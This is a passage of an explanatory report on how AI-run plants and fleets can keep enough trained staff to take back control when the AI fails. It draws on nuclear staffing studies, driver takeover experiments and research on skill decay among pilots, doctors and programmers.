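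Switching off the AI on a live process could itself cause an accident. Pickering's approach avoids this risk by running the event on a simulator and then feeding the readings to staff at the real plant. But readings recorded in advance don't get worse when somebody reaches a valve late. A simulator connected to the drill could show the effects of the delay as they happened.

One crew's success in a drill is also weak evidence that the other shifts would succeed. If each of five crews had only a 70% chance of passing, all five would still pass about one time in six. NRC guidance on equipment for extreme events quotes an industry recommendation to organize drills by team or crew and to evaluate every time-sensitive action within eight years. An eight-year cycle may be reasonable for procedures that seldom change, but an AI system might change several times a year. A site would do better to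 repeat the drill after any change that gives the AI more of the work, in addition to the practice individual operators need to keep up their skills.

### When every site needs help at once

Pickering's analysis could cover only eight hours because most of the world's nuclear engineers would still be free to help after an earthquake in Ontario. The 2011 Fukushima accident, in which a tsunami disabled several reactors on one site, led the NRC to check American plants against a harsher scenario. Companies had to assume that an event affected every reactor on a site, all alternating-current power failed for a long time, and the site was hard to reach for at least six hours.

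In one case, the NRC confirmed a company's finding that the staff on shift were enough. NRC staff reached the same conclusion in a later review, which included the emergency strategies that plants adopted after Fukushima. These were checks of the companies' own assessments, so they are weaker evidence than a full drill. But they show that a regulator can tell a company to leave outside help out of its calculation for a set period.

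An AI fault could cut off help even when the roads are open, because the people who might have come would be busy at their own sites. Suppose a company has ten plants running the same AI, and each plant's plan counts on six extra people from a central team of 12, which is enough for two plants. If a bad update disables the AI everywhere, the ten plants will need 60 people. An inspector who reads one plant's plan alone may miss this shortage.

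The company could hire 48 more people for the central team, but that would be expensive. It could also make all ten plants less likely to fail together by installing updates at one plant at a time or by running different systems at different plants. Neither measure would help much if the plants all depended on the same supplier's servers. If a plant's managers can't find out who else is counting on the same helpers, they should calculate its floor on the assumption that none of those helpers will be available before the plant's own off-duty staff can arrive.

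### Cheaper ways to check a crew

Dolecki and McRobbie report that the Canadian method took several months of work and a considerable investment. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guideline for Assessing Beyond Design Basis Accident Response Staffing and Communications Capabilities* (2012) allowed about three months to complete and validate a staffing analysis for an event that affects several reactors. A bottling plant or a small water company is unlikely to spend that much time and money.

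*Validation of the Minimum Staff Complement for the NRU Reactor* (Dadashi, Dadashi and Hughes, 2016) describes a smaller version used at Canada's NRU research reactor. Analysts interviewed a few shift engineers and an operator to choose the scenarios. For each scenario, they drew a table with tasks down the side and locations across the top, using coloured dots for people and arrows for the messages between them. The table made it easy to see when someone had to be in two places at once. The analysts then talked through the scenarios with staff from every role and ran a drill of the most demanding one. They concluded that the existing staff complement was sufficient, but the paper does not give the number.

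Dadashi and colleagues also cite more than 50 years of operation to support the complement. An AI-run site could not rely on its record in the same way, because years of smooth running would mostly show that the AI worked. The reactor's safety analysis also generally did not rely on human action until 15 minutes after a clear sign of a problem, but an AI that slowly becomes less accurate may never give a clear sign.

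For chemical plants, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has a method that takes even less work, which Brabazon and Conlin developed at the consultancy Entec. HSE describes it on its *Human factors* web page as essential guidance for assessing staffing before and after a change. In the first of its two parts, a team of five to ten people works through eight trees of yes-or-no questions about whether staff could detect a dangerous scenario, diagnose it and recover from it in time. The first question in one tree is whether the control-room operator ever goes out into the plant. If so, the team compares the longest absence with the shortest time in which an accident could become unrecoverable. If the absence is longer and there is no reliable way to alert the operator, the staffing arrangement fails the assessment.

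The second part rates the site on 12 "ladders", covering areas such as fatigue, training and willingness to shut the plant down. The training ladder runs from informal instruction by colleagues at the bottom to reviewing training whenever the process or the staffing changes at the top. Brabazon and Conlin left out an overall score because strength in one area could hide weakness in another.

Each scenario takes an estimated 45 minutes and each ladder about an hour, so ten scenarios and all 12 ladders would take around 20 hours of meetings, plus preparation. Trials at two companies revealed problems that a headcount would miss. At one site, an operator ran a batch process alone and was often out in the plant, so a contractor who caused a toxic gas leak might have gone to report it and found the control room empty. The trees also showed that if the operator collapsed during a night shift, an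 alarm or a leak might go unnoticed.

The method's main limitation is that it does not calculate a minimum. A company has to propose a crew, and the assessment shows whether that crew looks too small. The result also depends on who does the assessment. Brabazon and Conlin judged the method resistant to manipulation, but one participant at an industry seminar called it "very subjective and dependent on the auditor". *Safe staffing levels* (Wright and King, 2020) adds that the method concentrates on the control room and leaves out maintenance staff, firefighting staff and the allowances needed for shift patterns.

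The Energy Institute's *Safe Staffing Arrangements* (2004) extended the method to automated plants and added a ladder for them. The question about the operator's absence would suit AI especially well, because someone who supervises 20 machines remotely may be busy with another machine, just as a plant operator may be out in the plant.

Wright and King describe a site that used a simple timeline to answer a narrow staffing question. The site was closing down and had been cutting its shifts, but it still needed water at all times. If the normal supply failed, staff had one hour to fetch hoses, lay and connect them, start the backup generators and pumps, and open a valve. Analysts listed the steps, estimated the times in a desktop exercise and assigned each step to a post. The site then made those posts its minimum staffing. Nobody appears to have timed people carrying the hoses, which would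 have been an easy way to improve the estimates.

### From posts to employees

The figure of 4.2 employees per post does not account for leave, illness or training. An employee on a 40-hour week is paid for 2,080 hours a year. If leave, illness and training take 480 of those hours, 1,600 productive hours remain. Dividing the 8,760 hours in a year by 1,600 gives about 5.5 employees per post. At that rate, 82 posts need about 450 people. The 1,600 hours are illustrative, and each site should use its own figure.

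Other duties can increase the number of people needed. Wright and King suggest that administration and similar tasks might take 25% of each person's time, and they add one extra person for every four. This is slightly too few, because if people have only three-quarters of their time for operations, four people's worth of work needs 5.3 people. Staff can drop these other tasks during a short emergency, but they will have to return to some of them if the AI is out of action for months.

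An average also doesn't show the weeks when unusually few people are available. The CNSC expects a plant to plan for severe weather and pandemics, and to decide in advance how it will reduce the risk if a shift falls below the minimum. Dolecki and McRobbie describe electronic systems that warn people who try to leave before their replacements have arrived. An AI-run site could adopt a similar rule to slow or stop the process when the site has too few qualified people to take it back.

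For AI-run sites, the total number of staff is likely to be a bigger problem than the number on shift. Suppose a plant has to fill ten posts while its AI is running and 30 in its reversion mode. It employs 55 people, enough for the ten. When the AI fails, the plant can fill all 30 posts for one twelve-hour shift by calling in off-duty staff, so a drill that lasted one shift would not reveal a shortage. But the next shift needs another 30 people, and only 25 are left. To fill the posts for a full week, each of the 55 would have to work about 92 hours. Even with leave and training cancelled and everyone working 50 hours a week, the plant would need about 100 people.

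### On-call staff and shared helpdesks

People on call at home cost less than people on site, but some won't answer. If a site needs four extra people and has exactly four on call, each with a 70% chance of answering, it will get all four only 24% of the time. With eight on call, it will get at least four about 94% of the time, and with ten about 99%. If each person is on call at most one week in four, keeping ten on call takes 40 qualified employees.

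These percentages hold only if each person's availability is independent of the others'. A storm, a public holiday or a failed phone network can make many people unreachable at once. If there is a 5% chance that such an event cuts off everyone, no list of names will work more than 95% of the time. To count as reachable, a person must also be able to arrive in time and be fit to work. A site can measure this by calling people at night without warning and recording who could have come.

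Fleets of vehicles or robots often rely on *remote assistance*, in which a person helps a machine from a distance when it asks. The number of people this keeps busy is the number of machines, multiplied by the requests each makes per hour and the hours each request takes. If 1,000 machines each ask for help once every ten hours, and each request takes three minutes, they make 100 requests an hour, which is enough work for five people. If a fault makes each machine ask every half hour, they make 2,000 requests an hour, which is enough work for 100 people.

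Five people could not run the desk on the quiet day, because requests arrive irregularly and the queue would keep growing. With eight people, the standard formula for call centres (Erlang C) suggests that about one request in six would wait. On the bad day, those eight people could answer only 160 requests an hour. If every machine stops until someone helps it, around 800 of the 1,000 would still be stopped after the first hour.

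Whether eight people are enough then depends on the aim. If the machines are delivery robots that can wait safely on a pavement, the company has reached a safe state and lost a day's business. If they are vehicles blocking a road that ambulances need, the company has not reached a safe state. Real fleets have already had surges of this kind, which an average from ordinary days would not predict.

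### What an AI-run site would have to measure

All of these calculations need figures that an operator can collect only at its own site:

- the aim of take-back, with the output that customers need and how long staff may have to maintain it
- the events that could force a take-back, including AI faults that coincide with other trouble, and which other sites and suppliers each one would affect
- the time between the start of an AI fault and the moment staff notice it, and how long they then have before harm occurs
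- every task that people would have to take back, with its location, the qualifications it needs and whether it takes a second person
- the time each task takes today's staff without the AI, including the slowest attempts and the time to move real equipment
- the other tools that would stop working along with the AI
- the largest number of people busy at once in each role, in every limiting scenario, and the workload of those who coordinate them
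- the results of integrated drills for each crew, with nobody present beyond the minimum
- the productive hours an average employee works in a year, and the number of employees qualified for each post in the reversion mode
- the share of on-call staff who respond to an unannounced call and could arrive in time
- for a fleet, the number of requests per machine and the time each takes, both on an ordinary day and during a fault that affects every machine

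## Experiments on crew size and on taking over from automation

An integrated drill can show that a crew coped with an event, but not whether it would have coped with one person fewer or how much the equipment helped. To find out, researchers have to put crews of different sizes through the same event, which is expensive. Timing how quickly one person takes over from a machine is much cheaper, and researchers have done this many times, mostly in driving simulators. Nearly all the evidence comes from reactors and cars, so the numbers won't apply to an AI-run plant, though some of the patterns probably will.

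### Running a reactor with fewer people

In the 1990s, designers of new reactors proposed smaller control-room crews, but none of their submissions cited a test showing that such a crew could run the plant. Hallbert, Sebok and Morisseau (2000), in *A Study of Control Room Staffing Levels for Advanced Reactors*, tested eight crews from the Loviisa nuclear station in Finland.

Four of the crews worked in Loviisa's training simulator, which represented a conventional plant. Two of these crews had the normal four people, and two had three. The other four crews worked in a research simulator in Halden, Norway, set up as an advanced plant with more automation and a compact control room. Two of those crews had four people, and the other two had a pair of people, one of whom acted as both supervisor and operator.

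Every crew went through the same five accidents, which each lasted between one and two and a half hours. Three of them, including a total loss of the water that feeds the steam generators, were easy to recognize and familiar from training. The other two were harder to diagnose. In one, a leak also disabled some of the instruments that would have helped the crew find it. The researchers froze the simulator several times in each run to ask the operators what the plant was doing and how hard they were working. Three experts rated each crew's performance, and the researchers also scored how well the crew completed specific tasks.

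| Control room and crew | Experts' rating (1–10) | Critical tasks (1–5) | Cooling down and stabilizing the plant (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, four people | 7.30 | 2.00 | 2.60 |
| Conventional, three people | 5.57 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Advanced, four people | 7.47 | 3.80 | 3.90 |
| Advanced, two people | 8.04 | 4.00 | 3.50 |

In the conventional control room, the experts rated the three-person crews much lower than the full crews. In the advanced one, two-person crews did about as well as four-person crews. They scored half a point higher, but that could easily be chance. On the critical tasks, the small crews in both rooms roughly matched the full ones. They did worse at cooling the plant down and stabilizing it, apparently because they had dropped jobs that seemed less urgent. By that stage they had usually been working hard for an hour or more, so a test that stopped once the immediate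 danger was over would have missed the difference.

In the conventional room, even the full crew of four averaged only 2 out of 5 on the critical tasks. A company that compares a smaller crew only with its present one could therefore find no difference because neither is good enough.

Most of the extra work in the small crews fell on the supervisor. On a scale from 0 to 100, supervisors in small crews reported an average workload of about 49 over the first four stages of an accident, compared with 38.5 in full crews. The other operators' workload hardly changed. The supervisors who also operated the plant had the highest workload. They worried about losing the overall picture while at the controls, dealing with the authorities by phone, and being alone when their colleague went to check something in the plant. Supervisors at Pickering were also among the busiest people in its drill. Removing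 an operator may therefore leave a plant short of supervision, even if the remaining operators can do all the manual work. EASA was similarly concerned about losing the second pilot's cross-checks.

But extra people didn't always help. The researchers measured *situation awareness*, an operator's understanding of what the process is doing, by asking whether readings had risen, fallen or stayed the same and what they would do next. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score of four-person crews in the advanced room fell from 0.69 before the accident to 0.53 at its lowest, when some of their answers were little better than guesses. The two-person crews' score fell only from 0.79 to 0.71 over the same stages. Hallbert and colleagues had not expected this, and suggested that the room suited a smaller crew. An AI-run site that plans to call in help should check that its control room works for the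 larger crew as well as the usual two or three.

Several differences besides automation could have affected the scores, so the comparison does not establish that automation replaced two operators. The advanced plant's steam generators took about twice as long to boil dry, which gave the crew more time, and its operators sat close together around a shared display. It also had different crews, who were using unfamiliar equipment after two and a half days of training.

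The sample was also small. Each average in the experts' column comes from about 30 ratings of just two crews, so one unusually good crew could raise half the ratings. The researchers considered results with up to a 20% probability of arising by chance, instead of the usual 5%, because they thought missing a real effect was as bad as reporting a false one. That is reasonable for a safety study, but some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

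The most important limitation for sites run by AI is that the accidents were faults in the plant, and the crews kept their automation throughout. The experiment suggests that two people working with automation could handle a plant fault, but it provides no evidence that two people could run the plant after the automation had failed, which is what people planning the staffing of an AI-run site would need to know.

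More than 20 years later, *Staffing in small modular reactors* still called staffing policy for small reactors an open question. One reason is that some vendors plan a separate control room for each reactor, while others want to run several reactors from one room. A crew's performance in one arrangement may be a poor guide to performance in the other.

### Losing track of an automated process

Bainbridge warned that people who take over suddenly may not know what the process is doing. In a well-known later experiment, people made decisions in a navigation task with help from an expert system, an early form of AI. When the system failed, they took longer to decide for themselves, and this delay was associated with low situation awareness. The amount of awareness they lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept while the system was working.

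This problem can affect someone who did the task well by hand that morning, so it differs from fading skill, and refresher training won't solve it. It arises when a person stops making decisions and watches the results instead, which usually takes less thought and leaves less to remember.

One remedy is intermediate automation, which leaves people part of the work in the hope of keeping them involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested several ways of dividing a control task between a person and a computer. Later research on this idea has produced mixed results.

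*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) describes GridOptions, an AI tool in use in a power-grid control room. It gives operators evidence for and against a range of options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. Operators who compare options have to keep thinking about the state of the grid, so they should be better prepared if the tool fails. But comparing options takes time, and a company that bought AI to save labour may prefer a system that acts on its own.

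### How long drivers take to respond

Far more data on takeovers comes from cars than from control rooms. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the moment the car asked the driver to take over, or a hazard appeared, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but group averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

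To see what made the difference, they compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

| Change | Effect on average takeover time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More time available to respond | +1.35 s | Statistically significant |
| Using a handheld device beforehand | +1.33 s | Statistically significant |
| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 s | Statistically significant |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s | Statistically significant |
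| Receiving a request to take over, compared with none | −0.58 s | Statistically significant |
| Having eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | Five studies or fewer |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | Five studies or fewer |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Five studies or fewer |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Five studies or fewer |

The first result makes sense because drivers who have enough time check the mirrors and adjust their position before taking over. Those with less time respond sooner, but some brake or steer dangerously hard. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that a short takeover time need not be a design goal. A site that scored its operators only on speed could reward those who act before they understand the problem.

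The effect of practice matters most for AI-run sites. Drivers were one second faster at their second takeover, a difference of more than a third of the overall average time. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people were tested under more than one condition, so many of the recorded times probably come from drivers who had just practised. But someone at a reliable AI-run plant may be taking over for the first time in years. The published averages also leave out drivers who never responded.

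An average doesn't show how slow the slowest people are, and they matter most when a site needs every post to respond in time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) lists an experiment in which young drivers in dense traffic took 3.52 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. If the times followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in a hundred would need more than seven seconds. The paper classifies the experiment as urgent, which usually means that drivers had at most eight seconds before a collision.

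None of these figures measures response time in a control room, where people may have minutes and a much harder problem to understand. But an operator writing a maintenance report when the AI stops is in a similar position to the driver with a phone. Before counting operators as available, a site could test whether such side jobs slow them down.

### From touching the controls to stable control

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers measuring takeover time interpret the start of manual driving in two ways. Some measure until the driver is physically ready, for example with both hands back on the wheel. Others measure until the first deliberate input, which they usually define as turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Getting physically ready is close to a reflex, and the time it takes varies little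 between situations, while the time to the first deliberate input depends more on what the driver has to understand and decide.

The driver may not yet have stable control of the car at either moment. A driver who turns the wheel three degrees in the wrong direction can still record a short takeover time.

In the reactor experiment, the gap between acting and having control was much longer. The three-person crews in the conventional room were at the controls from the start, yet their situation awareness fell from 0.77 before the accident to 0.69, 0.67 and then 0.65 over the next three stages. The full crews in the same room regained most of the awareness they had lost. Judged only by how quickly they took the controls, both groups would have counted as successful.

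The AI safety proposal's example of a 30-minute limit for reaching stable manual control therefore needs a precise definition of stable control. A chemical plant might define it as keeping the main readings within set limits for another 30 minutes, without the repeated overcorrections that Bainbridge described. The plant could also ask the operators where the process is heading, because a process can stay steady for a while even if nobody understands it.

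People can also leave a takeover half finished. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2010 event at the Arkansas Nuclear One plant in which staff did not properly complete the transfer of the control rods from automatic to manual, and reactor power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds. The paper is a hazard analysis, not an experiment, but it identifies failures that an experiment could include, such as the AI no longer checking for faults before a person has fully taken over, or a person taking control without knowing the current state of the process.

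A larger crew would not necessarily prevent either of these problems. It might even add another if two operators each thought the other had taken control, so a drill should record who has control of what, and when.

### Warnings from the AI

An AI could give people time to catch up by calling them before it reaches its limits. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a design for power grids in which an AI agent sends an alarm in advance when its confidence in its own actions is low. The operator can then start studying the problem while the agent is still managing the grid.

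*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) explains a concept that could help to time such alarms. Every action on the grid has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action takes to work. Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 30 minutes and rerouting the power takes 10. The operator has to decide by minute 20. If someone who has not been following the problem needs 15 minutes to understand it and check a solution, the alarm has to come by minute 5. An alarm at minute 15 would still come before the last time to decide, but would leave the operator only five minutes.

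Liang and colleagues found that takeovers generally go better when drivers have somewhat more time than they need, but worse when they have much more. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. The researchers suggest predicting how long each takeover will take and adding a buffer. In a control room, operators would soon learn to ignore an agent that raised 40 alarms a night and then solved every problem by itself.

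A more basic weakness of the design is that an agent can warn people only about problems that lower its confidence. An AI would give no warning if it were confidently wrong, if its server had crashed, or if an intruder had taken it over. Early warnings could make many takeovers easier. But if a credible failure could occur without one, a site shouldn't use them to reduce its staffing floor, because that failure would probably still be the limiting scenario.

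Experiments could show how much the warnings help. Researchers could have operators take over the same simulated grid with ten minutes' notice, with one minute's and with none, and record how well they stabilize it. The experiments would also need to include failures that the agent does not detect, or the results would overstate how much the warnings help.

### Testing a crew without its AI

The reactor experiment compared crews over a few hours, and the driving studies measured seconds. A company that runs a plant by hand for three months must also deal with tired staff, shift changes and a growing backlog. The small reactor crews had trouble with the later tasks, which suggests that the effects of understaffing may get worse with time, but a two-and-a-half-hour experiment is too short to predict how a crew would perform in its second week.

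The participants were also better prepared than many future operators will be. The Loviisa crews were licensed, worked at the plant and had practised three of the five accidents. Mussi and colleagues report that grid engineers still explore solutions manually and check them in simulations. An experiment with these engineers would therefore measure skills that their successors might lack.

Simulators also remove the danger. Zhang and colleagues note that this may make drivers slower to react, so real takeovers could be faster. But fear might also make people act too soon or freeze, and simulator experiments can't show which effect would be stronger in a real plant.

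AI could also increase the work people have to take back. Leyli-abadi and colleagues explain that the main limit on airspace capacity is how much traffic controllers can monitor. If AI lets the same controllers handle 30% more flights and then fails at a busy hour, they will face more traffic than they have ever managed by hand. An experiment at today's traffic levels would underestimate how many controllers are needed, or how many flights would have to wait on the ground.

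A useful experiment for an AI-run site would test small and large crews on the same fault, both with the AI working and with it switched off, at the workload the AI normally handles. At least some runs should continue into the next shift, and some crews should consist of people who joined after the AI took over.

If a full crew fails 10% of the time and a smaller one 30%, then by a standard calculation researchers would need about 60 independent runs at each crew size to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hallbert and colleagues had ten runs in each condition, from only two crews. A single site may never have enough crews, but companies with similar plants could pool their results.

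A small experiment can rule out a crew that is clearly too small. If three of the first five runs fail, that is enough evidence to justify adding people or simplifying the reversion mode. Showing that a crew is large enough is harder, because a crew that passes all ten runs could still have a true failure rate of about 25%.

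## How fast manual skill fades and how much practice keeps it

The Loviisa crews were still running their plant when researchers tested them. Where an AI does the work, operators count towards the staffing floor only if they have *skill currency*, meaning they have done a task by hand recently enough to do it reliably now. Researchers do not seem to have tracked how long skill currency lasts among operators of an AI-run plant. The closest evidence comes from pilots, doctors and programmers, most of whom still did at least part of the work themselves.

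### What airline pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 pilots who flew Boeing 747-400s for US airlines. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience. In a NASA simulator, each flew arrivals, approaches and aborted landings with different parts of the automation switched off. A second pilot carried out their instructions but gave no advice.

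Their hand-flying held up fairly well. Only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot where to steer, turned off. When the pilots flew an arrival that way, they missed 15% of their assigned speeds and 10% of their assigned altitudes by a significant margin, compared with 8% and 2% on autopilot. With so few pilots, these differences could be due to chance.

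The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one finished without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Nearly all could still operate the older navigation equipment. They made errors because they did not keep checking where they were and what they had to do next.

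The researchers also disabled the system that would have warned the pilots, then made instruments fail. Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong. But when the altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 followed it away from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit were working. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots set off the stall warning, eight of them at least four times. Faulty sensors are also a likely cause of failure in an industrial AI, so operators could take over with the same bad readings that caused the failure.

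The study had no comparison group, and nobody had tested these pilots before they spent years with automation, so some may never have been good at the tasks they failed. But Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots kept their well-learned control skills but became significantly worse at remembering procedures, calculating and keeping track of the aircraft's position.

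Control skills do lose some precision, though. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a test of 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precise manual approach. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience did. A site therefore shouldn't assume that its longest-serving operators are the most ready to take over.

A half-automated mode can be harder to use than a manual one, which matters when choosing a reversion mode. After aborting a landing, the 747 pilots missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds when they steered by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but only 2 of 32 with both off. People may need to practise the half-automated mode separately.

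### Doctors who worked with and without AI

The best-known evidence of AI weakening an expert skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres used it on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

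Before, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 were experts who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

But the study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, the centres filled the free slots with patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. They adjusted for the patients' age and sex but could not rule out other differences between the two groups.

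In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Lost skill alone does not easily explain this, unless the AI was poor at making up for it. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) reports that other researchers have disputed that AI caused the decline, and that the original paper now carries a correction restoring a variable missing from its analysis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill in this way.

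A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no significant loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the clinics took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI.

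Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors used to having help might look less carefully on a day without it, then recover once the AI was permanently removed. If plant operators respond the same way, a crew could perform badly on its first shift without the AI and well a month later. The first shift would then need extra people or a slower reversion mode, even if later shifts did not.

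The Norwegian result is only mildly reassuring for an AI-run plant. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. Doctors in both countries also kept handling the instrument and inspecting the bowel themselves, which is much more practice than an operator gets when an AI moves the valves.

### People who learn the job after the AI arrives

New staff may never have learned to do the work manually. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar library, a package of ready-made code. A random half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 17% lower on the quiz and had not completed the tasks significantly faster. Engineer's Codex, a software newsletter, noted that the gap was largest on questions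 about finding faults in code. Programmers would need that skill early on if they had to take over from a coding AI.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups. Three groups, whose members asked for explanations or otherwise worked to understand the code, averaged 65% to 86% on the quiz. The other three averaged 24% to 39%. But the participants chose how to use the AI, and the groups were small, so the better scorers may already have been better or more curious programmers.

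The experiment measured how much people learned in a single session after being told to work as fast as they could. It did not test whether they caught up later, or whether experienced programmers forget what they already know. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) also stresses the difference between using existing skill and forming new skill, and says current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

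A larger but less controlled study, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), followed 10,419 users of Codeforces over several years. Codeforces is a programming practice site that does not enforce any limit on AI. Users who showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those who had made the rosters for major contests. Those contests do not allow AI, so their rosters may consist mainly of people who use it to practise more effectively. A plant could apply a similar test by counting new operators towards the floor only once they have run the process without AI.

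### How much of the work people would have to keep

Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, uses a simple model to estimate how much work people must do themselves to stay able to step in. Its equation comes from *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026). In the model, people work through a share *h* of cases themselves and approve the AI's output in the rest. The AI gets a share π of cases wrong. People learn at a rate φ from the failures they work on, so their learning is φπ*h*. They lose skill at a rate γ through the cases they only approve, so their loss is γ(1 − *h*).

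Skill stays constant when the two are equal:

φπ*h* = γ(1 − *h*), which gives *h* = γ / (φπ + γ).

If γ is 1 and φπ is 0.25, people have to work 80% of cases themselves. If the AI then makes half as many errors, φπ falls to 0.125 and the share rises to 89%, because people have fewer failures to learn from and have to work a larger share of cases to encounter enough of them.

Bauer applied the formula to five occupations. The last column below uses a variant in which people also learn from checking correct output, but half as fast as they do from failures.

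| Occupation | AI error rate | Share people must work | Share if checking also teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 30% | 75% | 59% |
| Legal research | 25% | 76% | 55% |
| Radiology | 10% | 92% | 67% |
| Audit | 20% | 75% | 50% |
| Social work | 35% | 81% | 69% |

If these shares were right, AI would save very little labour in any organization that wanted to keep its fallback. But Bauer calibrated them rather than measured them, using values that seemed reasonable in light of published studies, and some of those values are only loosely tied to the studies. The decay rate for programmers draws on falling employment among young developers, which doesn't directly measure how fast anyone forgets. For radiology, Bauer used the disputed colonoscopy study only as a sign that decay is fairly fast.

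Raising or lowering the decay rate by half gives 0.60 to 0.82 for software and 0.85 to 0.94 for radiology. The decay rate is a guess, so these ranges show how much the answer depends on it and are not margins of error around a measurement.

The results also depend heavily on which cases people learn from. In the basic model, people learn only from cases the AI would have failed at. That might be roughly true of learning to catch an AI's mistakes. It makes little sense for controlling a distillation column, where an operator gets practice from every valve adjustment, whether or not the AI would have made the same one. If every case taught as much as one the AI would have failed at, the formula would become *h* = γ / (φ + γ). The AI's error rate would no longer matter, and the shares for software and radiology would fall to about a half.

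Bauer thinks people learn little from checking correct AI output, and cites an experiment in which inexperienced readers rated far fewer mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The experiment shows that AI can mislead people while they check its output, but not how much they learn from checking, which Bauer calls the most valuable number to measure.

The model also fits the pilots poorly. Under its equation, people who work even slightly less than the required share keep losing skill until they have none. Most of the 747 pilots hardly ever flew without the autopilot and flight director, yet they could still fly that way. The equation may be more useful for navigation and fault-finding, skills the pilots did lose, but nobody has estimated its rates for those tasks either.

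### Practice required by law

Regulators have set practice minimums without a full theory of how skills fade. Gan and Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University and a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, summarize two American rules. A licensed reactor operator has to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in that role every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job. To fly a type of aircraft, an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in that type within the past 90 days.

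The reactor rule comes to 56 or 60 hours a quarter, about 11% of a full-time job. This is far below Bauer's shares, but the two aren't directly comparable, because a reactor operator can meet the requirement on quiet shifts with the plant's usual automation running. If an AI did most of the operator's work, 60 hours of watching a screen might satisfy the same rule.

Suppose instead that an AI-run plant required every operator to work five twelve-hour shifts a quarter with the AI off. A quarter has about 182 twelve-hour shifts. With 5.5 employees per post, the plant would need to run about 28 of them, or 15%, with the AI off. If it turned the AI off for only one shift a week, it would have 13 manual shifts a quarter, enough for only two people per post to meet the requirement. Even a fully staffed plant could then be unable to cover a week with operators who met it.

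The plant could reduce this burden by keeping only some employees in practice, provided there were enough of them to fill the roster for a long take-back.

The pilots' rule is easier to meet, but it does not cover the skills that gave Casner's pilots the most trouble. Three landings keep a pilot familiar with the aircraft but need not involve navigating without the flight computer. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later government auditors found that the agency was not well placed to determine how often pilots did so. An AI-run plant could avoid this problem by having its control system log who ran each task by hand and for how long.

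### Whether simulators can replace live work

Practice on a live process can be expensive. Running the Yokkaichi column by hand for one twelve-hour shift a week would raise its total steam use by about 5%. Some failures are also too dangerous to create on purpose. The reactor rules address this by letting operators rehearse abnormal events on a simulator, but operators must still work real shifts and pass an operating test every year.

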